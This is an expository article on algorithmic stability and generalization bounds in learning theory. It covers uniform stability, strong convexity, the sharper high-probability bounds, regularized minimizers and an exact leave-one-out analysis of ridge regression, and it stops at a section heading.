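# Strong convexity, the square loss and stability-based generalization bounds, compared with non-convex training

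## Stability, curvature and the generalization gap

A learning algorithm is stable if changing one training example barely changes its output. Learning theorists study stability because it helps to bound the generalization gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. Models nearly always do better on their training data, so a low training error means little without such a bound. Rogers and Wagner (1978) connected stability to generalization for classifiers that label a point by its nearest neighbours in the training set. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned the connection into a general method, and Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, extended it to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for training neural networks.

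In the best-understood cases, stability comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's parameters. If the loss is shaped like a steep-sided bowl, it has one lowest point, and changing one training example in ten thousand moves that point only slightly. If the bowl has a flat floor, the same change can move the lowest point a long way along the floor. Linear regression with the square loss gives a bowl, sometimes with a flat floor. The loss of a deep neural network has ridges and many separate valleys, so the stability guarantees are much weaker.

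### Risk and the gap

The training set S consists of n examples z₁, …, zₙ drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A model is a vector of parameters w, and f(w; z) is its loss on the example z. The population risk R(w) is the average loss over the distribution, and the empirical risk R_S(w) is the average loss over the n training examples. The generalization gap is R(w) − R_S(w), so it is positive when the empirical risk underestimates the population risk. (Hardt and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which makes no difference to bounds on the gap's size.) The excess risk is R(w) minus the lowest population risk that any model in the class attains. A model that gives the same answer to every question has almost no gap but usually a large excess risk.

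The generalization gap averages to zero for a model fixed before the data are collected. It generally does not for the output A(S) of a learning algorithm A, because A chose the parameters using the same examples on which the empirical risk is computed. In the extreme case, a lookup table stores every training input with its label and guesses on all other inputs. If the labels are coin flips, its empirical risk under the 0-1 loss is 0 and its population risk is about 1/2, however large n is.

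Uniform convergence, an older way to control the gap, bounds it for every model in the class at once. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, point to problems with convex losses in which some minimizers of the empirical risk generalize √d times worse than SGD, where d is the number of parameters. A uniform convergence bound must be large enough to cover those minimizers, while a stability bound only has to cover the model the algorithm returns.

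### Uniform and on-average stability

Call two training sets of the same size twins if they differ in a single example. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for all twin datasets S and S′ and every test point z,

E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε,

where the expectation runs over the algorithm's own random choices. Since S and S′ can trade places, the inequality limits the change in both directions. The lookup table fails badly: take out the example with input x, test at x, and the loss can jump from 0 to 1.

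Bousquet and Elisseeff defined uniform stability by removing an example, whereas Hardt and colleagues replace one. Replacement is a removal followed by an insertion, so an algorithm whose loss changes by at most β under removal changes by at most 2β under replacement. This explains many of the factor-of-2 differences between papers. Below, ε denotes stability under replacement.

Uniform stability is a worst-case condition, and it can fail for algorithms that behave well on typical data. Bousquet and Elisseeff give the k-nearest-neighbour classifier as an example. Under the 0-1 loss, removing a training example changes the classifier's loss by at most (4/n)√(k/2π) on average over datasets and test points. Under the absolute loss, the worst-case change is as large as the range of the labels. The 0-1 loss of a deterministic classifier at any point is either 0 or 1, so its uniform stability under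 that loss is also either 0 or 1. The theory therefore uses losses that vary continuously, such as the square loss, or averages over the randomness of the algorithm.

On-average stability is the expected, rather than worst-case, change in loss when a fresh example replaces a training example. The datasets are drawn from the distribution, and the loss is measured at the fresh example. At a third point independent of both datasets, the expected signed change would be exactly zero, because the two datasets have the same distribution. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use this notion for randomized algorithms and let ε depend on the data distribution and on the point where training starts. Uniform stability does not account for either.

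### Why a stable algorithm has a small gap

The proof takes a few lines. Draw a second, independent set of examples z′₁, …, z′ₙ, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with z′ᵢ in place of zᵢ. The population risk of A(S) is its expected loss on a fresh example, and every z′ᵢ is fresh, so

E[R(A(S))] = E[(1/n) Σᵢ f(A(S); z′ᵢ)].

The empirical risk averages f(A(S); zᵢ), the loss on an example that belongs to the training set. Now swap the names of zᵢ and z′ᵢ. Both come from the same distribution, so no expectation changes, and

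E[R_S(A(S))] = E[(1/n) Σᵢ f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)].

Subtracting gives

E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = E[(1/n) Σᵢ (f(A(S); z′ᵢ) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ))].

Each term on the right compares two models, trained on twin datasets, at the same test point. If the algorithm is ε-uniformly stable, each term has expected size at most ε, so the expected gap is also at most ε in size. This is Theorem 2.2 of Hardt and colleagues, who adapted an argument from the 2002 paper.

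Until the last step, the derivation is exact and the right-hand side is the algorithm's on-average stability, which therefore equals the expected generalization gap, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) stresses. Uniform stability gives only an upper bound on the expected gap, and the bound can be far too high. But uniform stability is easier to prove from the shape of the loss, and it supports statements about the particular dataset someone has, which on-average stability alone does not.

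### Four shapes of loss

The proof does not use curvature. Curvature matters when showing that a given algorithm is stable, and the standard assumptions for that are as follows.

- A loss is L-Lipschitz if its gradient in the parameters never exceeds L in norm. Then |f(u; z) − f(v; z)| ≤ L‖u − v‖, so nearby parameters have nearby losses.
- A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved: ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖.
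- A loss is convex if it lies on or above each of its tangents: f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩.
- A loss is γ-strongly convex if it lies above each tangent by at least a quadratic: f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ + (γ/2)‖u − v‖².

A parabola illustrates all four properties. Take a single parameter w and f(w) = (a/2)w², whose slope at w is aw and whose second derivative is a everywhere. It is smooth with β = |a|, convex when a ≥ 0, and strongly convex with γ = a when a > 0. When a is negative, the parabola opens downward and is not convex. If a ≠ 0, it is Lipschitz only on a bounded interval, with L = |a|B when w stays between −B and B. Strongly convex losses in general are also Lipschitz only on bounded regions, because their gradients keep growing with distance from the minimum. Theorems that assume a loss is both strongly convex and Lipschitz therefore need the parameters to stay in a bounded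 region.

With several parameters, the curvature depends on the direction. For example, (10w₁² + w₂²)/2 has largest second derivative β = 10 and smallest γ = 1. The square loss of a linear model on one example, (⟨w, x⟩ − y)², has second derivative 2‖x‖² along x and is flat at right angles to x. So with two or more parameters, this loss is convex and smooth but never strongly convex. Strong convexity has to come from averaging over examples that point in many directions, or from an added penalty.

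SGD minimizes the empirical risk one example at a time. At each step t, it picks a training example zᵢ, either at random or by cycling through a shuffled list, and updates the parameters to wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − α∇f(wₜ; zᵢ), where α is the step size. It stops after T steps. Stability analysis compares two runs that start from the same point and pick the same positions in the list, but use twin datasets. At nearly every step the two runs use the same example, and the change in the distance between them depends on the shape of the loss. On the parabola, a step turns w into (1 − αa)w, so it multiplies the distance by |1 − αa|. If a is positive and α is below 2/a, this factor is less than 1 and the step is contractive. If a = 0, the distance stays the same and the step is non-expansive. If a is negative, the factor is 1 + α|a| and the step is expansive, so later steps enlarge any difference introduced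 by the one example that differs. Because the loss is L-Lipschitz, ε is at most L times the expected final distance between the runs.

### Why the rate 1/n matters

A useful algorithm cannot have an ε much smaller than M/n, where M is the largest value the loss can take. Replacing the n examples one at a time turns any dataset into any other, and each replacement changes the loss at a given point by at most ε, so the total change is at most nε. If ε is much smaller than M/n, the algorithm therefore returns models with practically the same losses whatever data it receives. Regularized minimizers of strongly convex objectives reach this limit, with ε of order M/n.

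It was once also the level at which the theory worked well. A bound on the expected gap leaves open the possibility that the gap is large on the one dataset at hand. Nor does Markov's inequality close the hole, as Feldman and Vondrák point out, because the gap can be negative, and large positive and negative values can cancel in the average. Bousquet and Elisseeff closed it with a concentration inequality due to McDiarmid, which limits how far a function of n independent variables strays from its mean when no single variable can change it much. Replacing one example moves the population risk by at most ε and the empirical risk by at most ε + M/n. With ε measured by removal, as in their paper, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ

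R(A(S)) ≤ R_S(A(S)) + 2ε + (4nε + M)√(ln(1/δ)/2n).

If ε is measured by replacement, the 2 in the bound becomes a 1 and the 4 becomes a 2. With n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, setting ε = 1/n bounds the gap by 0.037, a useful guarantee. Setting ε = 1/√n = 0.01 gives a bound of 2.47, although no loss exceeds 1. More data does not help when ε = M/√n, because the term containing ε in the replacement version becomes M√(2 ln(1/δ)), which does not depend on n. For any δ below about 0.6, this term exceeds M, so the bound is vacuous at every sample size.

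Greater stability usually worsens the fit to the data somewhat. Feldman and Vondrák observe that for regularized minimizers of convex losses and for gradient descent on smooth convex losses, the expected risk is lowest exactly when ε is of order 1/√n, which is where the 2002 bound broke down.

### Closing the √n gap

The 2002 argument loses a factor of √n because it treats n small errors as if they all had the same sign. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) explains the lost factor by splitting the gap into one piece per example. For a model trained on S with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example, the piece gᵢ is the model's population risk minus its loss on zᵢ, averaged over the fresh example. The model's training set does not contain zᵢ, so gᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ, whatever the other examples are. By stability, the sum of the pieces differs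 from n times the gap by at most 2nε.

The pieces are nearly uncorrelated. Two pieces gᵢ and gⱼ can correlate only because gᵢ varies with zⱼ and gⱼ with zᵢ. Stability limits each of these variations to 2ε, so the covariance is at most 4ε². There are fewer than n² pairs, and each piece has size at most M, so the mean square of the sum is at most 4n²ε² + nM². Taking the square root, dividing by n and adding back the 2ε gives a root-mean-square gap of at most 4ε + M/√n. At ε = M/√n this is 5M/√n, which shrinks as n grows. The 2002 argument does not use the low correlation, so its bound would be the same even if all n pieces were copies of a single random variable.

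Feldman and Vondrák had proved a mean-square bound of this kind in 2018, along with a first high-probability improvement. For losses between 0 and 1, they showed that the gap exceeds 8√((2ε + 1/n) ln(8/δ)) with probability at most δ. At ε = 1/√n this bound falls like n^(−1/4), whereas the earlier one stayed constant. Their 2019 paper, *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, made the dependence on ε linear, up to logarithms. Bousquet and colleagues then shortened the proof and removed one of the logarithms. They group the examples into pairs, fours, eights and so on, and each of the log₂ n levels contributes a term of the same size, which leaves a factor of log n in the bound. They asked whether this factor was necessary. In August 2026, *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung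 and Nguyen) removed it by replacing the sum over levels with a single estimate.

| Year | Source | Bound on the gap, up to constants | Size at ε = M/√n, for fixed δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bousquet and Elisseeff | (√n·ε + M/√n)·√log(1/δ) | M |
| 2018 | Feldman and Vondrák | (√(εM) + M/√n)·√log(1/δ) | M/n^(1/4) |
| 2019 | Feldman and Vondrák | ε·log n·log(n/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n) | M(log n)²/√n |
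| 2019 | Bousquet and colleagues | ε·log n·log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n) | M·log n/√n |
| 2026 | Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | ε·log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n) | M/√n |

The table omits the constants, which are large. At ε = M/√n and δ = 0.05, the 2018 high-probability bound falls below M only with more than about 420,000 examples, and the 2026 bound, with its published constants, only with more than about 76,000. The mean-square bound, combined with Chebyshev's inequality, needs 500 examples. At δ = 10⁻⁶, however, it needs 25 million, while the 2026 bound needs about 1.6 million.

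### The floor under every such bound

Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, showed that no proof can improve this bound at constant confidence. For every n and every ε up to M, they built a learning problem and an ε-uniformly stable algorithm whose generalization gap is at least ε/4 + M/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64.

In their construction, each example is a vector along one of 4n² axes, pointing either way with equal probability, and the task is to reproduce the vector. With so many axes, there is a good chance that all the training examples lie on different ones. For each axis in the training set, the algorithm shifts its prediction by an amount of order ε towards the sign that occurred there. On new data, the shift lowers the loss for one sign exactly as much as it raises it for the other, so the population risk does not change. The shift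 always lowers the loss on the training set, which produces the ε part of the gap. The M/√n part comes from random variation in the sample. Half the axes carry vectors twice as long as the others, and a sample with somewhat more short vectors than long ones has a lower empirical risk.

Liu and Lu left open how the gap behaves at small δ. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) settled this with one bounded-loss regression problem whose gap matches the 2026 upper bound, up to constants, at every confidence level down to δ exponentially small in n. The learner is artificial, and its number of features is typically exponential in n, so the example is not evidence about how ordinary algorithms behave. It does prove that no one can improve the bound for all stable algorithms using ε and M alone. A better guarantee for a particular algorithm must use additional information, such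 as curvature.

Curvature can shrink ε, but it has no effect on the sampling term M/√n, which remains even when ε = 0. For example, if an algorithm returns the same model whatever its data, and that model's loss on each example is 0 or M with equal probability, then ε = 0, but the model's empirical risk still fluctuates around its population risk with standard deviation M/(2√n), or 0.005M at n = 10,000. So once ε has fallen to about M/√n, more curvature improves the high-probability bound on the gap by at most a constant factor. The sampling fluctuations average to zero in the expected gap, so reducing ε from M/√n to M/n reduces the bound on the expected gap by the same factor.

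Excess risk can also fall faster than 1/√n if the loss is strongly convex. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) note in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* that bounds on the generalization gap can never give an excess risk below order 1/√n, so they use a different argument. Excess risk compares the learned model with the best one on the same distribution. If the two models are close, their losses vary together across examples, and most of the sampling noise cancels in the difference. Strong convexity ensures that they are close, since a model with excess risk E is at a squared distance of at most 2E/γ from the best one. For an L-Lipschitz loss, the variance of the difference is then at most 2L²E/γ, and the noise in an average of n such differences is about √(2L²E/(γn)). Setting E equal to this noise and solving gives E = 2L²/(γn), a rate of 1/n. Klochkov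 and Zhivotovskiy proved a high-probability version for the exact minimizer of the empirical risk, with an extra factor of log n. In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed that factor in *Algorithmic Stability I*, leaving an excess risk of order L² log(1/δ)/(γn) that does not depend on the number of parameters.

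## Regularized minimizers: strong convexity added by a penalty

Adding a penalty λ‖w‖² to an average of convex losses makes the objective 2λ-strongly convex, even if the losses are flat in some directions. In 2002 Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that the exact minimizer of such an objective is uniformly stable, with ε of order 1/(λn). The penalty pulls the solution away from the best model, so a larger λ improves stability but worsens the fit.

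### The stability bound

Their Theorem 22 covers models that predict ⟨w, x⟩ for an input x, where every input has length at most κ. The cost of a prediction is convex in the prediction and changes by at most σ when the prediction changes by 1, so the loss is L-Lipschitz in w with L = σκ. Bousquet and Elisseeff state the theorem for kernel methods, which fit linear models to transformed inputs that may have infinitely many coordinates. The number of coordinates plays no part in the proof. The algorithm returns the w that minimizes

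F_S(w) = (1/n) Σⱼ f(w; zⱼ) + λ‖w‖².

With the square loss, this is ridge regression. By the theorem, deleting one training example changes the loss at any test point by at most σ²κ²/(2λn).

To prove it, let w be the minimizer with all n examples and v the minimizer after deleting zᵢ. Bousquet and Elisseeff keep the divisor n after the deletion, so the two objectives, F_S and F_S∖i, differ only by the term f(·; zᵢ)/n. A 2λ-strongly convex function rises above its minimum by at least λ times the squared distance from its minimizer. Applied to each objective in turn, this gives

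F_S(v) − F_S(w) ≥ λ‖v − w‖²,

F_S∖i(w) − F_S∖i(v) ≥ λ‖v − w‖².

Now add the two lines. The penalties and the losses on the other n − 1 examples cancel, and only the deleted example remains:

2λ‖v − w‖² ≤ (1/n)(f(v; zᵢ) − f(w; zᵢ)).

The right-hand side is the pull of zᵢ, the amount by which training on it lowers its own loss, divided by n. The two models' predictions at xᵢ differ by at most κ‖v − w‖, so the pull is at most σκ‖v − w‖/n. The distance appears squared on the left and only once on the right. Dividing through by it gives

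‖v − w‖ ≤ σκ/(2λn).

The predictions at any test point then differ by at most κ times this distance, so the losses differ by at most σκ times this distance, that is, by at most σ²κ²/(2λn).

Replacing an example instead of deleting it at most doubles the change, so ε = σ²κ²/(λn) = L²/(λn).

### Without curvature

If λ = 0, the inequality before the division becomes 0 ≤ f(v; zᵢ) − f(w; zᵢ), which means that deleting an example never lowers the loss on it. The inequality still holds, but it no longer contains the distance between the minimizers, so it cannot bound that distance.

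A simple case shows that stability really is lost and that the constant in Theorem 22 is the best possible. Suppose that only one training input points along a certain axis, that it has length κ and label y > 0, and that the loss is the absolute loss, so σ = 1. If u is the model's coordinate along this axis, the objective there is |κu − y|/n + λu². While κu < y, the loss term has slope −κ/n and the penalty has slope 2λu, so the minimizer is u = κ/(2λn), provided that this value satisfies κu < y. Without this training example, the minimizer is u = 0, so deleting it moves the minimizer by exactly κ/(2λn) and changes the loss on it by exactly κ²/(2λn).

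When λ is below κ²/(2yn), the model fits the example perfectly. Deleting the example then changes the loss at that point from 0 to y, however large n is. If λ = 0, every value of u is a minimizer after the deletion, as in the flat-floored bowl.

Bousquet and Elisseeff concluded that a stable algorithm has to depart from plain empirical risk minimization and accept some extra training error. This is right for losses without curvature of their own. Their analysis also leaves out the unpenalized intercept that practitioners usually add to a support vector machine. The penalty adds no curvature in the direction of that intercept, and they left open whether the theory could include such an intercept.

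### Support vector regression with numbers

One of their worked examples is support vector regression, whose loss is zero for errors smaller than a fixed tolerance and grows with slope 1 beyond it. Here σ = 1, so deleting a training example changes the loss by at most κ²/(2λn).

To use this in a high-probability bound, one also needs a cap M on the loss. If the labels lie between 0 and B, the all-zero model has an objective of at most B. The minimizer does at least as well, so λ‖w‖² ≤ B and no prediction exceeds κ√(B/λ) in size. The loss is then at most κ√(B/λ) + B. (The published example leaves out the + B, which the argument requires when the prediction and the label lie on opposite sides of zero.)

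With κ = B = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.1, deleting one training example changes the loss by at most 0.0005, and the loss is capped at 4.16. By the 2002 bound, the generalization gap is then below 0.30 with probability 0.95. Clipping the predictions to the range of the labels lowers the cap to 1 and cannot make the algorithm less stable, but the bound only falls to 0.26 because nearly all of it comes from the stability term.

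The table repeats the clipped calculation for three penalties. It also shows the bound that follows from Chebyshev's inequality and the mean-square estimate 4ε + M/√n, and the most the penalty can add to the risk if the best model w* has norm 1.

| λ | ε (replacement) | 2002 bound on the gap | Mean-square bound on the gap | Cost of the penalty, λ‖w*‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 1 |
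| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.063 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.47 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

With λ = 1 the gap is guaranteed to be small, but the model may be useless because the penalty can raise the loss by as much as the largest possible loss. That increase is negligible with λ = 0.01, but the 2002 bound is then vacuous and only the later bound gives a usable guarantee.

### Choosing λ

The last column comes from comparing the minimizer w_λ with w*. Since w_λ minimizes the penalized objective, R_S(w_λ) ≤ R_S(w*) + λ‖w*‖². Averaged over datasets, R_S(w*) equals R(w*), because w* does not depend on the data, and R(w_λ) exceeds R_S(w_λ) by at most ε. Hence the expected excess risk satisfies

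E[R(w_λ)] − R(w*) ≤ λ‖w*‖² + L²/(λn).

The first term grows with λ and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = L/(‖w*‖√n), where it is 2L‖w*‖/√n. With L = ‖w*‖ = 1 and n = 10,000, the best penalty is 0.01 and the bound is 0.02. A penalty ten times too large or ten times too small raises the bound to 0.101. If λ stays fixed while n grows, the bound never falls below λ‖w*‖².

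Because ‖w*‖ is unknown in advance, *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) instead uses a known bound D on the norm of every model in the class. It obtains an excess risk of about 4LD/√(δn) with probability at least 1 − δ.

For general convex losses no algorithm can improve on the 1/√n rate. An example is the loss −zw for w between −1 and 1, where z is a coin flip worth +1 or −1 whose mean is either 1/√n or −1/√n. The best model is w = 1 in the first case and w = −1 in the second, with a risk of −1/√n in both. The average of n flips has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so quite often its sign is the opposite of the mean's. A learner that then picks a w with the wrong sign has an excess risk of at least 1/√n.

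### Losses with curvature of their own

If the loss on each example is already γ-strongly convex, the proof of Theorem 22 works without a penalty, with γ/2 in place of λ. The plain empirical minimizer then has ε = 2L²/(γn). Since there is no penalty term to add to the bound, the expected excess risk is also at most 2L²/(γn). This bound falls as 1/n and is smaller than the best penalized bound, 2LD/√n, when γ exceeds L/(D√n). For smaller γ, adding a penalty gives a better bound. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues get 4L²/(γn) instead of 2L²/(γn) because they use the curvature of only one of the two objectives.)

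A penalized objective is also strongly convex, and its minimizer approaches the best model for that objective at a rate of 1/n. The drawback of the penalty is that this model differs from w*.

Estimating a mean shows where the faster rate comes from. Let z be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let the loss be (w − z)²/2. The empirical minimizer is the sample average, which misses the true mean by about √(2/(3n)). If the expected loss had a constant slope, as in the coin example, an error of this size would raise it by about 1/√n. Here the expected loss is quadratic with its minimum at the true mean, so the increase is half the squared error, which averages 1/(3n). The general bound, with L = 2 and γ = 1, gives 8/n, which has the right rate but is 24 times too high.

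The same example shows how much of the sampling noise cancels, which lets the excess risk fall below the M/√n floor. With n = 10,000, the empirical risk of a fixed model near the mean fluctuates by about 0.0024, mostly because some samples contain more zeros than others. An extra zero lowers the loss of all models near the mean by almost the same amount, so it distorts the risk estimate but hardly affects which model looks best. As a result, the excess risk averages only 0.00003.

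The floor applies to losses that vary a lot between examples. In November 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen replaced M in the main sampling term with the standard deviation of the learned model's loss on new data. If ε and the population risk are both of order 1/n, their bound on the gap itself is of order 1/n.

### High-probability versions of the fast rate

The excess risk is never negative, so Markov's inequality turns the bound on its average into one that holds with probability 1 − δ. The new bound is larger by a factor of 1/δ, which is a million when δ = 10⁻⁶. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suspected that this factor could be reduced to log(1/δ), which is about 14 in that case, and the high-probability results of 2021 and 2026 described earlier confirmed this.

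The main step in Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy's 2021 proof handles the dependence between the model and its training data. It shows that, up to a stability error, the sampling noise in the gap is the same as for a model trained on a separate, independent dataset. Subtracting the loss of w* on each training example then leaves an average of independent differences, to which standard inequalities apply. For the noise to shrink as the model improves, the mean square of this difference must be at most a constant times the excess risk. This is the Bernstein condition. Strongly convex Lipschitz losses satisfy it, by the variance calculation in the previous section, and so do some losses without strong convexity. When a bounded loss satisfies it, the theorem's only other requirement is uniform stability.

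If an algorithm stops with an empirical risk Δ above the minimum, strong convexity guarantees only that its output lies within √(2Δ/γ) of the exact minimizer, so the bound grows by a term of order L√(Δ/γ). Keeping the 1/n rate requires Δ of order 1/n². Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy calculate that gradient descent on the full dataset reaches this accuracy in about n² steps for non-smooth losses and about log n steps for smooth ones.

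### Rates near 1/n²

*Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)* (Zhu, Li and Liu, 2024) obtains a still faster rate by applying stability to gradients instead of losses. If the population risk R is γ-strongly convex, the excess risk of w is at most ‖∇R(w)‖²/(2γ). The gradient of the empirical risk is zero at the empirical minimizer, so the population gradient there equals the gradient's generalization error. If that error is of order 1/n, the bound on the excess risk is of order 1/n².

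Their theorem assumes that the loss is non-negative, strongly convex, smooth and Lipschitz. It also requires n to be at least 16(β/γ)² ln(6/δ). Under these conditions the excess risk is at most of order

R(w*) log(1/δ)/n + (log n)² log²(1/δ)/n²,

so it reaches 1/n², up to logarithms, only if the best model's own risk R(w*) is of order 1/n or less. Small risk matters because a smooth, non-negative loss has a small gradient wherever the loss is small, so the sampling noise in the gradients nearly vanishes. Earlier results at the same rate relied on uniform convergence and needed n to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which this one does not.

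The assumption on R(w*) is restrictive. For a fixed data distribution, R(w*) does not change with n, so the 1/n² term dominates only until n reaches roughly 1/R(w*), after which the rate is 1/n again. If β/γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the theorem applies only from about 7,700 examples, so there is a 1/n² phase only if R(w*) is below about 0.00013. If R(w*) = 0, the strongly convex losses of all examples have the same minimizer, and a single example is enough to find it.

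Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen replaced the requirement that every single loss be strongly convex with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which makes the empirical risk steep wherever it is well above its minimum. Some convex functions with a flat region of minimizers also satisfy this condition. They also removed the logarithms of n. They kept the low-noise assumption and proved that the 1/n² rate cannot hold in general without it. In mean estimation, for example, the loss is smooth and strongly convex, but R(w*) = 1/3 and the excess risk averages 1/(3n).

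### Learning where uniform convergence fails

In most of learning theory, a penalty keeps the models simple, so that the empirical risk is close to the population risk for all of them at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found convex problems in which this explanation fails but stability still explains why the regularized minimizer generalizes.

In their main example, the models are the vectors w of length at most 1, and each example reveals a random half of the coordinates of an unknown vector x. The loss is the distance between w and x on the revealed coordinates, which is convex and 1-Lipschitz. If x is always zero, the best model is w = 0, with a risk of 0. With more than 2ⁿ coordinates, the probability that at least one is hidden in all n examples is above 0.63. The unit vector along a hidden coordinate has an empirical risk of 0 but a population risk of 1/2, because a new example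 reveals that coordinate half the time. With infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate is hidden with probability 1, whatever the sample size.

Empirical risk minimization can fail even when the empirical minimizer is unique. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added a tiny term to the loss that pulls every coordinate towards 1, which makes the minimizer unique. Its risk is still at least 1/2, while the best attainable risk is at most 0.01.

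The penalty λ‖w‖² solves both versions. The bound 2L‖w*‖/√n does not depend on the number of coordinates, so the excess risk goes to zero as n grows, even with infinitely many coordinates. Uniform convergence still fails for the penalized objective, because the unit vector along a hidden coordinate has a training loss 1/2 below its expected loss. The algorithm succeeds because it never returns that vector.

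A hard limit on the norm, ‖w‖ ≤ r, cannot replace the penalty, although people often treat the two as interchangeable. If x is always zero, r must shrink to 0 as n grows, because a hidden coordinate can be as large as the limit allows. If x is always a unit vector, r must instead grow to 1, so no r chosen in advance works in both cases.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues generalized from such examples to show that a learning problem with a bounded loss is learnable if and only if some algorithm is stable and its empirical risk approaches the lowest attainable as n grows. Stable here means that replacing one of the n examples changes the loss little, averaged over the choice of example, which is weaker than uniform stability. One half of the proof is the argument used above to choose λ, in which the excess risk is at most the stability plus the gap between the algorithm's empirical risk and the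 lowest attainable.

The other half starts from any algorithm that learns the problem and runs it on only √n of the n examples. Replacing an unused example has no effect, so the average change is at most 2M/√n. Because this construction leaves most of the data unused, an excess risk of 1/√n becomes n^(−1/4). The theorem identifies which problems are learnable, but it does not lead to good algorithms.

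Uniform convergence does hold for the models in Theorem 22. When the loss depends on w only through a linear prediction, and the inputs and the norm of w have fixed bounds, it holds even with infinitely many coordinates. So for support vector machines and ridge regression, stability gives a guarantee that uniform convergence also gives.

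## Ridge regression: the square loss worked out exactly

Theorem 22 bounds the effect of one example for any convex Lipschitz loss. With the square loss, the penalized objective is quadratic in w, so its gradient is linear and its minimizer solves a system of linear equations. We can therefore calculate exactly how far the minimizer moves when we remove an example, and compare the general bound with the true change.

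### Removing one example

Ridge regression returns the w that minimizes

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σⱼ (⟨w, xⱼ⟩ − yⱼ)² + λ‖w‖².

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n inputs and y the vector of targets. Setting the gradient to zero gives Aw = Xᵀy, where A = XᵀX + λnI and I is the identity matrix. A is invertible when λ > 0, so w = A⁻¹Xᵀy.

Now delete example i, keep the divisor n as before, and call the new minimizer v. The deletion takes xᵢxᵢᵀ out of A and yᵢxᵢ out of the right-hand side:

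(A − xᵢxᵢᵀ)v = Xᵀy − yᵢxᵢ.

Moving the term xᵢxᵢᵀv to the right and multiplying by A⁻¹ gives

w − v = A⁻¹xᵢ sᵢ, with sᵢ = yᵢ − ⟨v, xᵢ⟩.

Here sᵢ is the left-out residual, the error on example i of a model that never saw it. It looks as if one must retrain to find sᵢ, but the inner product of the last equation with xᵢ removes the need. It gives ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ = hᵢsᵢ, where hᵢ = xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ is the leverage of example i. The fitted residual rᵢ = yᵢ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ is therefore (1 − hᵢ)sᵢ, so

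sᵢ = rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

The leverage hᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the left-out residual sᵢ that training on the example removes. With a leverage of 0.09, training on the example closes 9% of the distance between prediction and target. The loss on the example falls from sᵢ² to (1 − hᵢ)²sᵢ², a drop of hᵢ(2 − hᵢ)sᵢ². The average of (rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ))² over the training set, where rᵢ is the training residual, is the leave-one-out error. This is the average loss of n models, each tested on the one example left out of its training set, but computing it takes only one fit.

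The matrix of second derivatives of F_S is 2A/n = 2(C + λI), where C = XᵀX/n. Along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue μ, the objective therefore has second derivative 2(μ + λ), where 2μ comes from the data and 2λ from the penalty. Theorem 22 uses only λ because it also covers losses with no curvature. For ridge regression, one can replace λ in the bound on ‖w − v‖ by λ + μ_min, where μ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of C. The gain is limited when there are many features, because if no input is longer than κ, the d eigenvalues sum to at most κ², so μ_min is at most κ²/d.

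### The textbook bound on two datasets

For targets between 0 and B, Bousquet and Elisseeff take the loss to change by at most σ = 2B per unit change in the prediction. By their Theorem 22, deleting one example then changes the loss at any test point by at most 2κ²B²/(λn). With n = 1000, λ = 0.01 and κ = B = 1, this bound is 0.2.

Suppose there is a single feature, 999 of the inputs are zero, and the remaining example has input 1 and target 1. Then A = 1 + 10 = 11 and the leverage of this example is 1/11. Without it the model predicts 0, so the left-out residual is 1 and the fitted residual is 10/11. Deleting the example raises its loss by 1 − (10/11)² ≈ 0.17, close to the bound.

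Suppose instead that all 1000 inputs equal 1. Then A = 1010, each leverage is about 0.001, and deleting an example changes the loss on any example with input 1 by at most 0.002, whatever the targets. The bound is 100 times too high because it leaves out the curvature from the data. Replacing λ = 0.01 with λ + μ_min = 1.01 lowers it to 0.002. A worst-case bound that depends only on λ must also hold when an example points in a direction no other example covers.

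The change in the prediction also depends on the test input x. It equals xᵀA⁻¹xᵢsᵢ, which is zero when x = 0, as it is for 999 of the 1000 inputs in the dataset of zeros. *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (2020) builds on this with a stability measure that depends on both the deleted example and the test point. This improves the bounds for regularized least squares when the average change over test points is much smaller than the largest change.

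### The square loss is not Lipschitz

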